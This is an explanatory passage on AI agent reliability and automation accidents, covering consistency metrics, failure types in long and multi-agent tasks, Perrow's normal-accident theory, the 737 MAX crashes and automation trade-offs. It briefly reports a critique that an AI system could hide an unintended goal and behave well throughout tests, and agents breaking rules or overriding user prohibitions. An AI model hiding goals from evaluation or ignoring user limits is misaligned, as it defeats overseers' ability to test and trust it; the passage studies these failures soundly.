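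Error-incoherence is the share of a system's error that comes from variance. It does not measure whether the system contradicts itself or undermines its own plans, which is what "incoherent" ordinarily means. By this measure, a broken program that always prints the same wrong answer is perfectly coherent, and a nearly perfect system whose rare mistakes are random is almost completely incoherent.

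The paper mixes two meanings of coherence when it cites a 2023 survey. In the survey, a few people ranked 60 entities, including animals, companies and AI models, by intelligence, and others ranked them by coherence. The entities that ranked as more intelligent also ranked as less coherent. But the survey defined coherence as behaviour that fits a single, consistent set of goals, which is different from making the same mistake in 30 attempts.

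*Latent Coherence* (2026) uses another meaning of incoherence, testing whether a model's probability estimates are consistent with one another. If a model puts the chance that a customer has moved at 20 per cent, its estimate of the chance that her address is wrong should be a weighted average of its estimates for people who have moved and people who haven't. A wording that made models reason for longer neither improved nor worsened this consistency, so the link between long reasoning and erratic errors does not extend to every sense of incoherence.

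Critics also doubted that results on test questions would apply to future systems. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question may not have learned the answer. Its bias is weak evidence about whether a much more capable model would pursue a goal that its makers did not intend. A system that hid such a goal might also behave well throughout the tests, and the goal would then not affect the measurements.

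The experiments also allow other explanations. Comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question controls for the question's difficulty, but a long chain of reasoning may contain plausible arguments for more of the answer options than a short one. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of how the questions are built, regardless of the model. This objection matters more for a theory of AI than for a supervisor, because if unusually long attempts tend to have scattered errors, they are worth running again whatever the cause.

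Hägele and colleagues accepted part of the criticism. They agreed that the term "coherence" had caused confusion, because they had measured only how consistent a model's errors are across attempts, and they adopted the narrower term "error-incoherence". In a revised summary, they describe the relation between model size and error-incoherence as inconsistent, and the result on long tasks as their most robust.

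They defended the approach itself. They replied that AI companies work to reduce total error, not to change its mix, so it is worth asking what failures will remain in a very capable system, and that measured trends are a better guide to this than thought experiments. By their definition, a system that steadily pursued a hidden goal would count as biased. But a test can detect that bias only if it gives the system a chance to act on the goal, so the critics' point about hidden goals stands.

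Hägele and colleagues believe that the goals used to train the models were close to the intended ones on their tasks. They worry that if developers train a model on a badly chosen goal, the resulting bias will come to dominate as other errors shrink. Their results are good evidence that the 2025 models made more erratic errors on harder questions with known answers, but weak evidence about the failures of much more capable systems.

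### Consistency and the rest of reliability

Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power judge a system by more than its average performance. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) do the same for AI agents, dividing reliability into four dimensions. An agent is consistent if it behaves the same way each time it attempts a task, and robust if it copes with reworded instructions, faulty tools and changed data formats. It is predictable if its stated confidence is a good guide to whether it has succeeded, and safe if it seldom breaks rules and does little harm when it does.

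Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, at three levels of difficulty. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, where the agent issues refunds and changes bookings. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the remaining 26.

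Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers turned off the randomness in the models' output where they could, so agents run with ordinary settings may be less consistent than the ones tested.

They measure outcome consistency as the average, over all tasks, of

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at a task. Suppose a customer who is entitled to a refund asks for it five times under identical conditions, and the agent approves it three times and refuses it twice. Then p is 0.6 and the score is 0.04. Four approvals would give 0.36 and five would give 1. Five refusals would also give 1, because an agent that always fails is at least consistent.

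Two agents that each succeed in 60 per cent of their runs can differ widely in outcome consistency. An agent that always succeeds at the same six tasks in ten and always fails at the other four scores 1, while one that succeeds in three runs out of five on every task scores 0.04. With only five runs per task, an agent whose every result was a coin toss would score about 0.2 on average, because five tosses can't split evenly and sometimes all land the same way.

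The newer models were much more accurate than the older ones but only slightly more reliable overall, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the actual success rate, improved noticeably, although the agents were still overconfident on τ-bench. The newest models also broke far fewer rules on τ-bench. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

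Outcome consistency across runs was low and barely improved. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so, perhaps because they can attempt a task in more ways. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. They handled faulty tools well, but rewording an instruction without changing its meaning lowered some models' accuracy.

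Discrimination, the ability to tell the cases an agent gets right from those it gets wrong, generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse at it. An agent can be well calibrated without discriminating at all. If it succeeds at 70 per cent of its tasks and always reports 70 per cent confidence, its confidence is correct on average but does not help a supervisor choose which results to check.

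On GAIA's harder tasks, calibration and discrimination became modestly worse, and most models' use of time and computing became less predictable. Outcome consistency typically rose or fell steadily with difficulty, depending on the model. Some models were most consistent on the hardest tasks, probably because they nearly always failed them. The researchers had thought consistency might be lowest at medium difficulty, where success and failure are about equally likely.

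Outcome consistency depends only on whether each run succeeded, so this result is compatible with the more erratic errors that Hägele and colleagues found on hard questions. An agent that fails a task five times in five different ways still scores 1. A supervisor may therefore be able to predict that an agent will fail at a hard task without knowing what it will do wrong.

The results are somewhat uncertain because an AI model judged the rule violations and the researchers used only one way of connecting the models to tools on each benchmark. With 26 tasks, τ-bench is also too small for a good estimate of how often rare but serious failures occur.

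### How long agent tasks break down

Success rates over repeated runs show how consistently an agent fails, but not what went wrong. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) investigates the errors themselves using HORIZON, a set of tests made by lengthening short tasks, either by inserting necessary steps or by joining several tasks into one. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 attempted the longer tasks on websites, on an operating system's command line, in databases and with a simulated pair of robot arms.

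Success on command-line and database tasks held up for a while as the tasks grew longer, then dropped sharply. On robot-arm tasks it fell immediately. GPT-5-mini succeeded at 93 per cent of the shortest ones, and at 41, 26 and 7 per cent of successively longer ones. For the web and command-line tests, the researchers started from tasks that GPT-5-mini had completed in a trial run. An inconsistent agent would have completed some of those by luck, so part of the later drop may not be due to length.

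The researchers sorted the failures into seven types. The examples in the table are from database work.

| Type of breakdown | Example |
|---|---|
| Environment | Someone renames a column, and the agent goes on using the old name. |
| Instruction | A user asks for customers who have left, without defining "left", and the agent applies a definition the company doesn't use. |
| False assumption | The agent takes it for granted that every table has a column for the creation date. |
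| Planning error | The agent deletes the backup before it has finished moving the data. |
| Catastrophic forgetting | The user forbids any change to the payment tables, and much later the agent proposes one. |
| History error accumulation | An early table wrongly includes deleted records, which inflates every later total. |
| Memory limitation | The database has hundreds of tables, and the agent retains only part of their structure. |

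Catastrophic forgetting and memory limitation look alike to an observer but have different causes. In catastrophic forgetting, the agent stops acting on an instruction that is still in the text it is working from. With a memory limitation, the information is no longer in that text, because the record of the task grew too long or a summary left it out.

Wang and colleagues had an AI model label 1,995 failures from 3,132 runs. Planning errors were the most common type overall for both GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, but the two models failed in quite different ways on the same kind of work. On the command line, 58 per cent of GPT-5-mini's failures were planning errors and 25 per cent were memory limitations, while Claude Sonnet 4 failed mainly because of the environment (44 per cent) or the instructions (23 per cent). If a company changes the model behind its agent, its existing safeguards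 may therefore address the wrong failures.

History error accumulation accounted for 0.1 per cent of command-line failures and no failures elsewhere. This is surprising, since an early mistake can easily spoil the steps that depend on it. The labelling method may explain the low rate. If the label names the most immediate cause, an early planning error that ruins twenty later steps counts only as a planning error.

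The labels are also somewhat uncertain. Two experts who labelled the same 40 failures had an agreement score of 0.61, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI model's agreement with one human labeller was 0.84. Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks get longer, but they counted failures by setting and model, not by length, so their counts don't show how the mix changes as a task grows. Both models date from 2025, and newer agents can complete much longer tasks, so the lengths at which success collapsed are out of date.

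Some of these breakdowns probably recur from run to run. An agent that misunderstands how a company defines a customer who has left is likely to make the same mistake again, and the user can prevent it by adding the definition. An agent that forgets about the payment tables at step 80 might not forget in the next run, and the user has already given the instruction that should have prevented the error. HORIZON did not measure how consistently each type occurs, so this is only a plausible guess.

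### What an average success rate leaves out

If an agent completes 90 per cent of its tasks in a test, a company with similar tasks can expect about ten failures in every hundred. But the figure doesn't show whether the same tasks fail every time. Suppose the company runs the same hundred tasks every day for five days. If the same ten always fail, the other 90 will succeed on all five days. If each task instead has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing each day, only about 59 will.

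If the same tasks always fail, retrying them is useless, so the company should give them to a person or change the agent's instructions. If failures are random, a second attempt succeeds nine times in ten, but someone must first notice the failure and be able to undo its effects.

An average success rate also doesn't show how much harm failures do, or whether rewording the task slightly would change the result. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that perfect success would guarantee consistency, but current agents are far from it on realistic tasks. They think an agent that succeeds at 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable as a system that runs alone.

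The company can fill some of these gaps by running a sample of its own tasks several times. Running 20 tasks five times each costs about as much as running 100 tasks once. It gives a less precise estimate of the average success rate, but it helps the supervisor tell which tasks she should do herself and which the agent can retry.

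## Failures that arise between the parts of a complex system

Testing an agent by itself, even repeatedly, won't reveal a failure that depends on the other software it works with. Suppose the customer agent marks one of two duplicate records "inactive" before it merges them. Once an hour, a billing program closes the account of every customer marked inactive. If the billing program runs between the marking and the merge, a paying customer loses her service. Both programs worked as intended, and both would have passed if the company had tested them separately.

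### Perrow's normal accidents

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of accidents caused by unforeseen interactions. His encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* starts from the premise that nothing people design, build and run is perfect. Designers know this and add alarms, buffers and spare parts. But occasionally two or more failures, perhaps small ones, interact in a way nobody anticipated and together defeat the safeguards.

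Perrow argues that a system's vulnerability depends on two variables. The first is whether its parts interact linearly or in complex ways. Interactions on an assembly line are linear, so a failure in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with one near the end. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one, a complex interaction that can let a fault affect stages that seem unrelated. Shared components, feedback loops and instruments that show the plant's state only indirectly also make interactions more complex.

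The second variable is coupling. In a tightly coupled system, steps must happen in a fixed order and without delay, and there is little slack and few substitutes, so a disturbance spreads before anyone can work out what is wrong. A dam is tightly coupled but linear, so people can understand why it failed even if they could not have stopped it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because another teacher can stand in for an absent one and administrators can delay or reverse a bad decision.

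Perrow expects unforeseen interactions to cause accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, such as nuclear plants. The billing problem has both features on a small scale, because two programs use the same field for different purposes and the account closes before anyone looks at it. If a person had to approve closures at the end of each week, the same interaction would probably do no harm.

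At Three Mile Island, four failures interacted. Three of them had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made things worse by following their training. More than half of the reactor core melted. Perrow thinks all of it might have melted without the insight of someone who arrived about two hours into the accident.

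Perrow calls a failure that arises between the parts of a complex system a "system accident." Such accidents are rare, but he considers them "normal" because the possibility is built into the system. Far more accidents come from preventable component failures. Perrow concedes that the accidents at Bhopal and Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger were not system accidents, because designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes. He still concludes that society should abandon, shrink or redesign some systems whose accidents could kill hundreds of people at once.

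The theory also implies a conflict over who should make decisions. Tight coupling requires central control, because events move fast and only the top of the organisation sees the whole system. Complex interactions also require local control, because only the operators closest to the equipment can make sense of small, odd failures. Perrow found no clear way to have both without a costly redesign.

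### Why testing falls behind

A system with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of parts that could interact. Accidents like the one at Three Mile Island involve combinations of more than two parts, and the number of these combinations grows much faster as parts are added.

| Parts | Pairs | Groups of three | Groups of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 4,845 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | 3,921,225 |

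At one test a minute, checking every pair of parts in a 100-part system would take about three and a half days, and checking every group of four would take seven and a half years. Some of these tests are unnecessary because many parts never affect one another, but the estimates also assume that each part has only one state. If each part has ten states, one pair has 100 combinations to test, and the order of events may matter as well.

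Designers can reduce the number of interactions instead of trying to test them all. Suppose they divide the 100 parts into ten groups of ten and allow each group to communicate with the others only through a single interface. There are then 450 pairs of parts within the groups and 45 pairs of groups, or 495 in total, a tenth of the original number. This reduction depends on the groups being separate, and a shared password or power supply can connect them again.

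### How much of the theory survives

Some researchers challenged Perrow by studying organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) examined flight operations on aircraft carriers, and others studied air traffic control, electricity grids and firefighting teams. These researchers attributed the organisations' safety to agreement that safety matters, constant learning, local authority and redundancy, meaning more than one person or device for the same job. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing, and at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops the aircraft.

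These cases are a weaker objection to Perrow than they seem. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the organisations were neither complex nor tightly coupled in his sense. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. In peacetime, a carrier can delay or divert its aircraft. The high-reliability researchers themselves described staff who knew almost everything technical about their work. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book from the same school, also acknowledges that the units they studied did not necessarily represent the larger organisations around them. The evidence suggests that loosely coupled systems can be very safe, which Perrow never denied.

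Dulac and colleagues also think Perrow was too pessimistic. They agree that redundancy can add complexity and cause accidents. In 1966, a piece of zirconium fitted as an extra safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, melting part of the core. Redundancy also fails when the duplicates share a weakness. A Lockheed L-1011 lost oil pressure in all three engines on a flight from Miami because mechanics had left the seals off three newly installed oil plugs. But engineers can also make a system safer by removing a hazard, simplifying a design or adding an interlock that makes a dangerous action impossible. Many of these methods reduce complexity, so making a complex system safer doesn't always make it more complex.

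The two variables are also hard to measure. Hopkins argues in *The limits of normal accident theory* that Perrow's concepts are ill-defined, that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents and that it has little relevance to policy. If investigators can classify a system as complex and tightly coupled only after it has failed, they cannot use the theory to predict accidents.

*Normal accident theory validated* (Wolf, 2002) compared 70 US oil refineries over five years and found that a refinery's resources were related to how often it accidentally released hazardous substances. Wolf suggests that managers can create tight coupling through their budgets, even when the manufacturing process doesn't require it. In related work, Wolf estimated refineries' complexity by counting their possible states. Refineries that were both complex and tightly coupled had more releases, fires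 and explosions. This supports Perrow's theory, but a refinery with more equipment also has more places where a leak can start.

Sammarco, in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, tried to measure complexity in software requirements. Thirty-two people used simpler and more complex versions of a simulated lighting control system, and found the complex versions less predictable, harder to observe and harder to use. Five of Sammarco's 15 measures of the system's structure correlated with these judgments. The study did not measure accidents, so it is better evidence that complexity confuses users than that it causes accidents.

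Perrow's variables are therefore more useful for comparing designs than for predicting accident rates. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning share his view that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. This is one reason they doubt that laboratory findings on the degree of automation apply to places like nuclear control rooms.

Perrow's theory needs extending because it assumes that accidents begin with failures. The Mars Polar Lander crashed although its parts worked correctly. Its landing legs generated spurious signals when they opened during the descent. The engineers had been told to expect such signals on landing, so the software treated them as a sign that the craft had landed and shut down the engines too early. Dulac and colleagues use the case to distinguish reliability, which means that each part meets its specification,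 from safety, which depends on how the parts interact. The customer agent could perform its own tasks perfectly and still be unsafe when used alongside the billing program.

### Mode errors and automation surprises

The operator of an automated system is also one of its parts and can interact badly with the others. Many systems have modes, which are settings that change what the same input does. On early Airbus A320 aircraft, pilots used one knob to set either the angle of descent or its speed. In one mode, "33" meant a gentle descent of 3.3 degrees, and in the other it meant a steep one of 3,300 feet a minute. A mode error occurs when someone does what would be right in one mode while the system is in another.

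In the 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods showed why mode errors are a particular problem with automation. Unlike a simple device, which changes mode only when its user changes it, an aircraft's flight management system also changes mode by itself, for instance when the aircraft reaches a selected altitude. Pilots therefore have to keep track of changes they did not make. If they lose track, they may experience an automation surprise, in which the aircraft does something they did not expect or fails to do something they expected.

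In an experiment that Sarter and Woods published in 1994, 20 airline pilots flew a simulated flight with events designed to probe their knowledge of the flight management system. The pilots could operate the system in standard situations, but many had gaps in their understanding that could matter in an unusual emergency. In 2000, Sarter and Woods reported a full simulation of flights on the A320, which had more autonomous automation. Pilots still made mode errors and were still surprised by the automation, and they had more opportunities to intervene too late, or not at all, when it did something undesirable.

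In 2007, Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens reported a study that tracked the eye movements of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots as each flew a difficult one-hour simulator scenario. The pilots watched basic information such as speed and altitude far more than the displays that showed the automation's mode. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, or to notice when the system changed mode. Sometimes they saw the new mode but did not work out what it would make the aircraft do. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke problems, so the results show how mode errors happen but not how common they are on ordinary flights.

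Researchers still disagree about the explanation. Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, contrasts two models, one that compares an individual's thinking with a norm and one that looks at how people and machines make sense of a situation together. Under the first model, the remedy might be to train pilots to check the mode display, whereas under the second, a display that pilots must remember to check is part of the problem. The eye-tracking results are compatible with both models because they record where pilots looked but not why the display didn't attract their attention.

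Automated functions can also be in conflicting modes. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2009 crash of a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 near Amsterdam. The system that controls engine power wrongly entered the mode used just before touchdown and reduced power. The autopilot was still following the descent path, so it had to raise the nose as the aircraft slowed, until the wings no longer produced enough lift.

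### The Boeing 737 MAX accidents

Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs equipped with MCAS, a function that pushed the nose down if the aircraft seemed close to a stall, based on a sensor that measures the angle at which air meets the wing. Each aircraft had two such sensors, but the original MCAS used only one at a time.

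Van Paassen and colleagues explain that MCAS acted when the measured angle was high, the autopilot was off and the flaps were fully retracted. It moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down for about 8.5 seconds, and did so again if the conditions still held. A sensor stuck at a high reading could therefore trigger MCAS repeatedly, however often the pilots corrected it.

According to the final report by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, a replacement sensor on the Lion Air aircraft read 21 degrees too high. The same fault had appeared on the previous flight. The crew of that flight, with a third pilot in the cockpit, eventually switched off the electric motor that moves the tail and finished the journey. On the next flight, the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer. The first officer's corrections were weaker, and the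 aircraft went into a dive.

The aircraft also used the false sensor reading to correct its measurements of air pressure, so the captain's instruments showed an altitude more than 200 feet too low and a speed 13 knots too low. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and other warnings indicated low speed and a difference between the two sides' readings. The crew had to choose among several checklists while MCAS kept pushing the nose down.

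Boeing's designers and test pilots expected crews to recognise an MCAS fault as a runaway trim, an unwanted movement of the tail for which pilots already had a checklist. In a 2019 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested the unwanted movement in a simulator without the sensor failure that might cause it, so the test pilots did not face the other alarms. The test showed that pilots could handle the movement, but not that they would recognise it when many things seemed to be going wrong.

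The crew of the Ethiopian flight switched off the electric motor. But the aircraft was flying so fast that the forces on the tail made it extremely hard to move by hand. The crew switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Investigators disagreed about how much weight to give the crew's actions, and the American board objected that Ethiopia's final report contained too little about them.

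The accidents only partly meet Perrow's definition of a system accident. Relying on a single sensor for a function that can push the nose down was an avoidable design decision, and the sensor itself failed. But one shared part disturbed several functions at once and left the pilots little time, much as Perrow would expect in a complex, tightly coupled system. Van Paassen and colleagues point out that a person watching the sensor's reading could have seen that it was false, because the aircraft was climbing normally while the reading indicated a stall. MCAS could not compare the reading with how the aircraft was flying.

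Boeing's updated version of the function also requires the two sensors to agree, and it acts only once for each high reading. These changes prevent the sequence that occurred in 2018. Because of them, five conditions must now hold before the function acts, so pilots have a more complicated rule to understand if it ever behaves unexpectedly.

### What counts as an automation failure

It is unclear whether the automation failed if MCAS did what its programmers intended with the data it received. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2023), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that researchers often define automation failure too narrowly, as the breakdown of the automated device. But the term becomes too broad if it covers every human misunderstanding of automation. They propose three categories and treat a fourth separately.

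| Category | Example with the customer agent |
|---|---|
| Elementary automation failure | The agent's connection to the database breaks. |
| Systemic automation failure | The agent and the billing program both work as designed but close a paying customer's account. |
| Breakdown in human–automation interaction | The supervisor believes the agent is in test mode, but it is changing live records. |
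| Human and organisational slips (set apart) | The company never teaches the supervisor how to stop the agent. |

Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, supports the systemic category but questions treating human slips separately. A person's misunderstanding can result from a misleading product name or poor training, so it may not be independent of the automation. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, doubts that researchers need a strict classification. Calling an event an automation failure directs investigators to the technology, while calling it a human performance problem directs them to the operator, and either label can let the organisation escape responsibility. Chiou would allow several labels for one event, which might bring everyone responsible for it into the discussion.

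Van Paassen and colleagues classify failures by their mechanism. Basic failures are broken components, such as sensors and motors. In design failures, the automation works as built, but its designers misjudged the goal or the situation. Coordination failures occur when people can't see, understand or override what the automation is doing. Systemic failures occur when several functions interfere with one another. Their account of the MAX fits all four categories, which supports Chiou's argument for overlapping labels.

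Two other replies to Skraaning and Jamieson focus more on what the operator can see. In *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, Mumaw (2024) wants displays to show the automation's current target, whether its data are valid, when it is approaching a limit and how to intervene. Dekker and Woods's *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024) warns of systems that take an action suited to a different situation, such as acting to prevent a stall when the aircraft isn't stalling. Mumaw's display would help with such a system only if the operator had time to read it.

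People may also respond differently when the failing part seems intelligent. Cooke describes an experiment in which three-member teams photographed targets with a simulated drone, with a researcher's accomplice playing an AI system as the third member. When a display failed, the two real participants shared information and worked around the fault. When the supposed AI misunderstood a request, they could get past the problem only by repeating the request, but many gave up and moved on to the next target. Some thought the fault must be theirs because they were newcomers.

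### Failures among cooperating AI agents

Companies increasingly divide work between several AI agents, for example with one planning, another writing code and a third checking it. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines more than 1,600 recorded runs from seven such systems and identifies 14 types of failure in three groups. The table shows each group's share of the failures.

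| Group | Share | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating finished steps (16%), not knowing when to stop (12%), disobeying the task's requirements (12%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against their own reasoning (13%), drifting off the task (7%), not asking for clarification (7%) |
| Checking the result | 24% | Checking wrongly (9%), checking partly or not at all (8%), stopping too early (6%) |

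In less than 3 per cent of failures, an agent withheld information or ignored what another agent had told it. Most of the common failures, such as repeating a finished step, could also affect an agent working alone, so the counts don't show that poor communication is the main weakness of these systems. But they may miss some of its effects, since an agent may repeat a step because no other agent told it that the step was finished.

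A type of failure can also be common without doing much harm. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same labels to both failed and successful runs of AI agents that diagnose problems. With Google's Gemini-3-Flash model, repeated steps appeared in 71 per cent of failed runs and 59 per cent of successful ones. Incorrect checking appeared in 66 per cent of failed runs but only 14 per cent of successful ones. Improving the checks therefore looks more promising than eliminating repetition, although harder tasks might cause both the bad checks and the failures.

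Even people find it difficult to name the type of failure. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people independently labelled 536 runs, using four categories drawn from Cemri and colleagues' list. Their agreement score for the main category was 0.62, about the same as for the two experts who labelled HORIZON's failures. They also marked the earliest step at which someone could usefully have intervened. All three chose the same step in 74 per cent of runs, and at least two did in 96 per cent. The step may be more useful than the category to a company repairing a system.

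Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not remove all these failures. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes reducing them by having several agents do the same work and accepting what they agree on. The agents may all make the same mistake, however, which is the weakness in redundancy that left the L-1011 without oil pressure.

Rare failures are also easy to miss when developers review a small number of runs. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 6 broad categories and 26 specific types. A random sample of 50 runs was enough to find all the categories, but it found only about 21 of the types on average, and even samples of 500 missed about one type. The rarest types included agents sharing too little information, agreeing with one another too readily, and refusing to revise a mistaken view.

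## Why more autonomy helps in normal use and hurts when the system fails

As the degree of automation rises, routine performance improves and workload falls, but people do worse when the automation fails. Human-factors researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the saying "the higher the tree, the harder it falls" (Wickens, 2021, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*). Suppose the company lets its customer agent merge duplicate records, which it previously only flagged. While the agent works well, the update goes faster and the supervisor has less to do. But if it starts merging the wrong records or breaks down halfway, she has to take over a job she hasn't been doing.

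According to the lumberjack effect, the more an automated system had been doing, the more trouble the people who depend on it will have when it stops working. A supervisor should therefore cope worse after losing an agent that merged records than after losing one that only flagged them.

### The 2014 meta-analysis

The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by Wickens, Linda Onnasch, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey, which statistically combined 18 earlier experiments in fields such as aviation and process control. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task, and all but four used students as participants.

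In each experiment, the team ranked manual work 0 and the automated systems above it by degree of automation. This method can't rank a system that fully automates an early stage against one that partly automates a later stage, but none of the experiments required that comparison.

The team then ranked the conditions in each experiment by their results, treating two conditions as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant. For each experiment, the team calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings. It is +1 if the result rises with every increase in automation, −1 if it falls with every increase, and 0 if there is no overall trend. The last column of the table gives the average tau across the experiments.

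| As automation increased | Experiments | Rose | No clear trend | Fell | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 12 | 3 | 1 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after a failure | 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | 2 | 4 | 6 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | 2 | 4 | 5 | −0.29 |

The improvement in routine performance is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The evidence for the harms is weaker, with p values of 0.03 for manual performance after a failure and 0.049 for situation awareness (knowing what is happening in the task and what is likely to happen next). Both tests were one-tailed, meaning they looked for an effect only in the predicted direction. The fall in workload is the least certain result, because its published p value is 0.056 but the published test statistic, −1.28 from 12 experiments, corresponds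 to about 0.11.

These correlations measure how consistently the results moved in one direction, but not the size of the effects. The team used ranks because few of the original studies had reported effect sizes. A small but significant difference therefore counts as much as a large one, and an experiment with few participants will often produce ties.

A company deciding how much to automate needs to know the sizes of the gain and the loss. Suppose that letting the agent merge records saves $20 on every run that goes well but adds $2,000 to the cost of every run that fails. The extra automation pays for itself only if fewer than about one run in 100 fails. If a failure adds only $200, the limit is one run in 11. The meta-analysis supports assuming a gain when runs go well and a loss when they fail, but it doesn't provide the amounts.

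### The boundary between analysing and choosing

Some researchers had recommended a medium degree of automation to get most of the benefits without the drawbacks. The meta-analysis found no such level, but it suggested that the trade-off is sharpest at the boundary between systems that analyse information and systems that choose actions. An agent crosses that boundary when it goes from flagging two records as likely duplicates to recommending which one to keep.

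In the six experiments that compared systems on opposite sides, the degree of automation had an average correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with manual performance after a failure. The team's explanation is that people who choose an action themselves have to work out what is going on, and they remember what they produce better than what they read. Someone who only approves a recommendation loses that advantage. The team advised designers to leave people some part in choosing and carrying out actions wherever they may have to take over.

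The figure of −0.90 is less reliable than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured manual performance after a failure, and both came from Manzey's group in Berlin. In one of them, the loss appeared at a different point.

### One experiment step by step

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. The system normally ran by itself. When a part such as a valve or sensor failed, an alarm came on, and the student had to find the cause and order the right repair. The repair took 60 seconds, during which the student had to control the affected subsystem by hand. Students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon whenever it appeared.

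One group of 14 worked without help. Three other groups of 14 each had a different aid:

- The first aid diagnosed the fault.
- The second also listed the actions to take.
- The third carried out those actions once the student had confirmed them.

All three aids gave the same diagnoses. The researchers told the students that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

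The experiment had five blocks of 40 minutes, with six faults in each. Everyone worked by hand in the first block, and the three groups used their aids in blocks two to four. The fourth block ended with a seventh fault, which the aids diagnosed wrongly. In the fifth block, everyone worked by hand again. The design therefore tested two kinds of failure, wrong advice from the aid and loss of the aid.

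While the aids worked, students using them diagnosed almost every fault correctly, compared with 81 to 86 per cent in their first block. Students with the third aid benefited most. They identified a fault in about 21 seconds, compared with 28 for students with the other two aids, and let the oxygen level stray out of range for 103 seconds, compared with about 140. Their workload also fell the most. Their faster identification is odd, since the diagnoses were identical. They spent less time checking, and on the most complex faults they tended to skip the tests needed to confirm the diagnosis.

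The costs were less consistent. When the aids disappeared, no group diagnosed faults less accurately than in the first block, and students identified them faster than before. Students who had used either of the first two aids had become better at controlling oxygen by hand, while those who had used the third had become slightly worse. Manzey and colleagues call this evidence weak, and the significant result came from a comparison that pooled the first two groups. That result counts as a correlation of −0.82 in the meta-analysis.

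The harm appeared on one of three measures, and only with the aid that carried out actions. The aid that recommended actions did no more harm than the one that only diagnosed, although the proposed boundary lies between those two. Practice may explain this, since students using either of those aids controlled the oxygen themselves during every repair, while students using the aid that carried out actions never did.

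When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, six of the 14 students using the first version followed it, as did seven using the second and five using the third. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly. Having an aid made students much more likely to misdiagnose this fault, but the aid's degree of autonomy made no clear difference.

Other experiments with similar tasks have produced conflicting results. Lorenz and colleagues (2002), cited by Manzey and colleagues, found that people returned to manual work more successfully after using an aid that acted unless they vetoed it than after using one that only recommended actions. People who had the veto had spent more time checking the aid's diagnoses, perhaps because the system gave them a fixed interval to do so. If that explanation is right, the time a system allows for checking may matter as much as the number of stages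 it automates.

### Does the trade-off hold for professionals?

Students who have practised an unfamiliar task for a few hours may react differently from people who do it for a living. In their 2018 essay on levels of automation, Jamieson and Skraaning singled out the four experiments in the meta-analysis whose participants were not students. As automation increased, routine performance rose in one, fell in one and showed no trend in the other two. Only one of the four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured manual performance after a failure, and it found no effect. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the meta-analysis offers little support for predictions about complex work.

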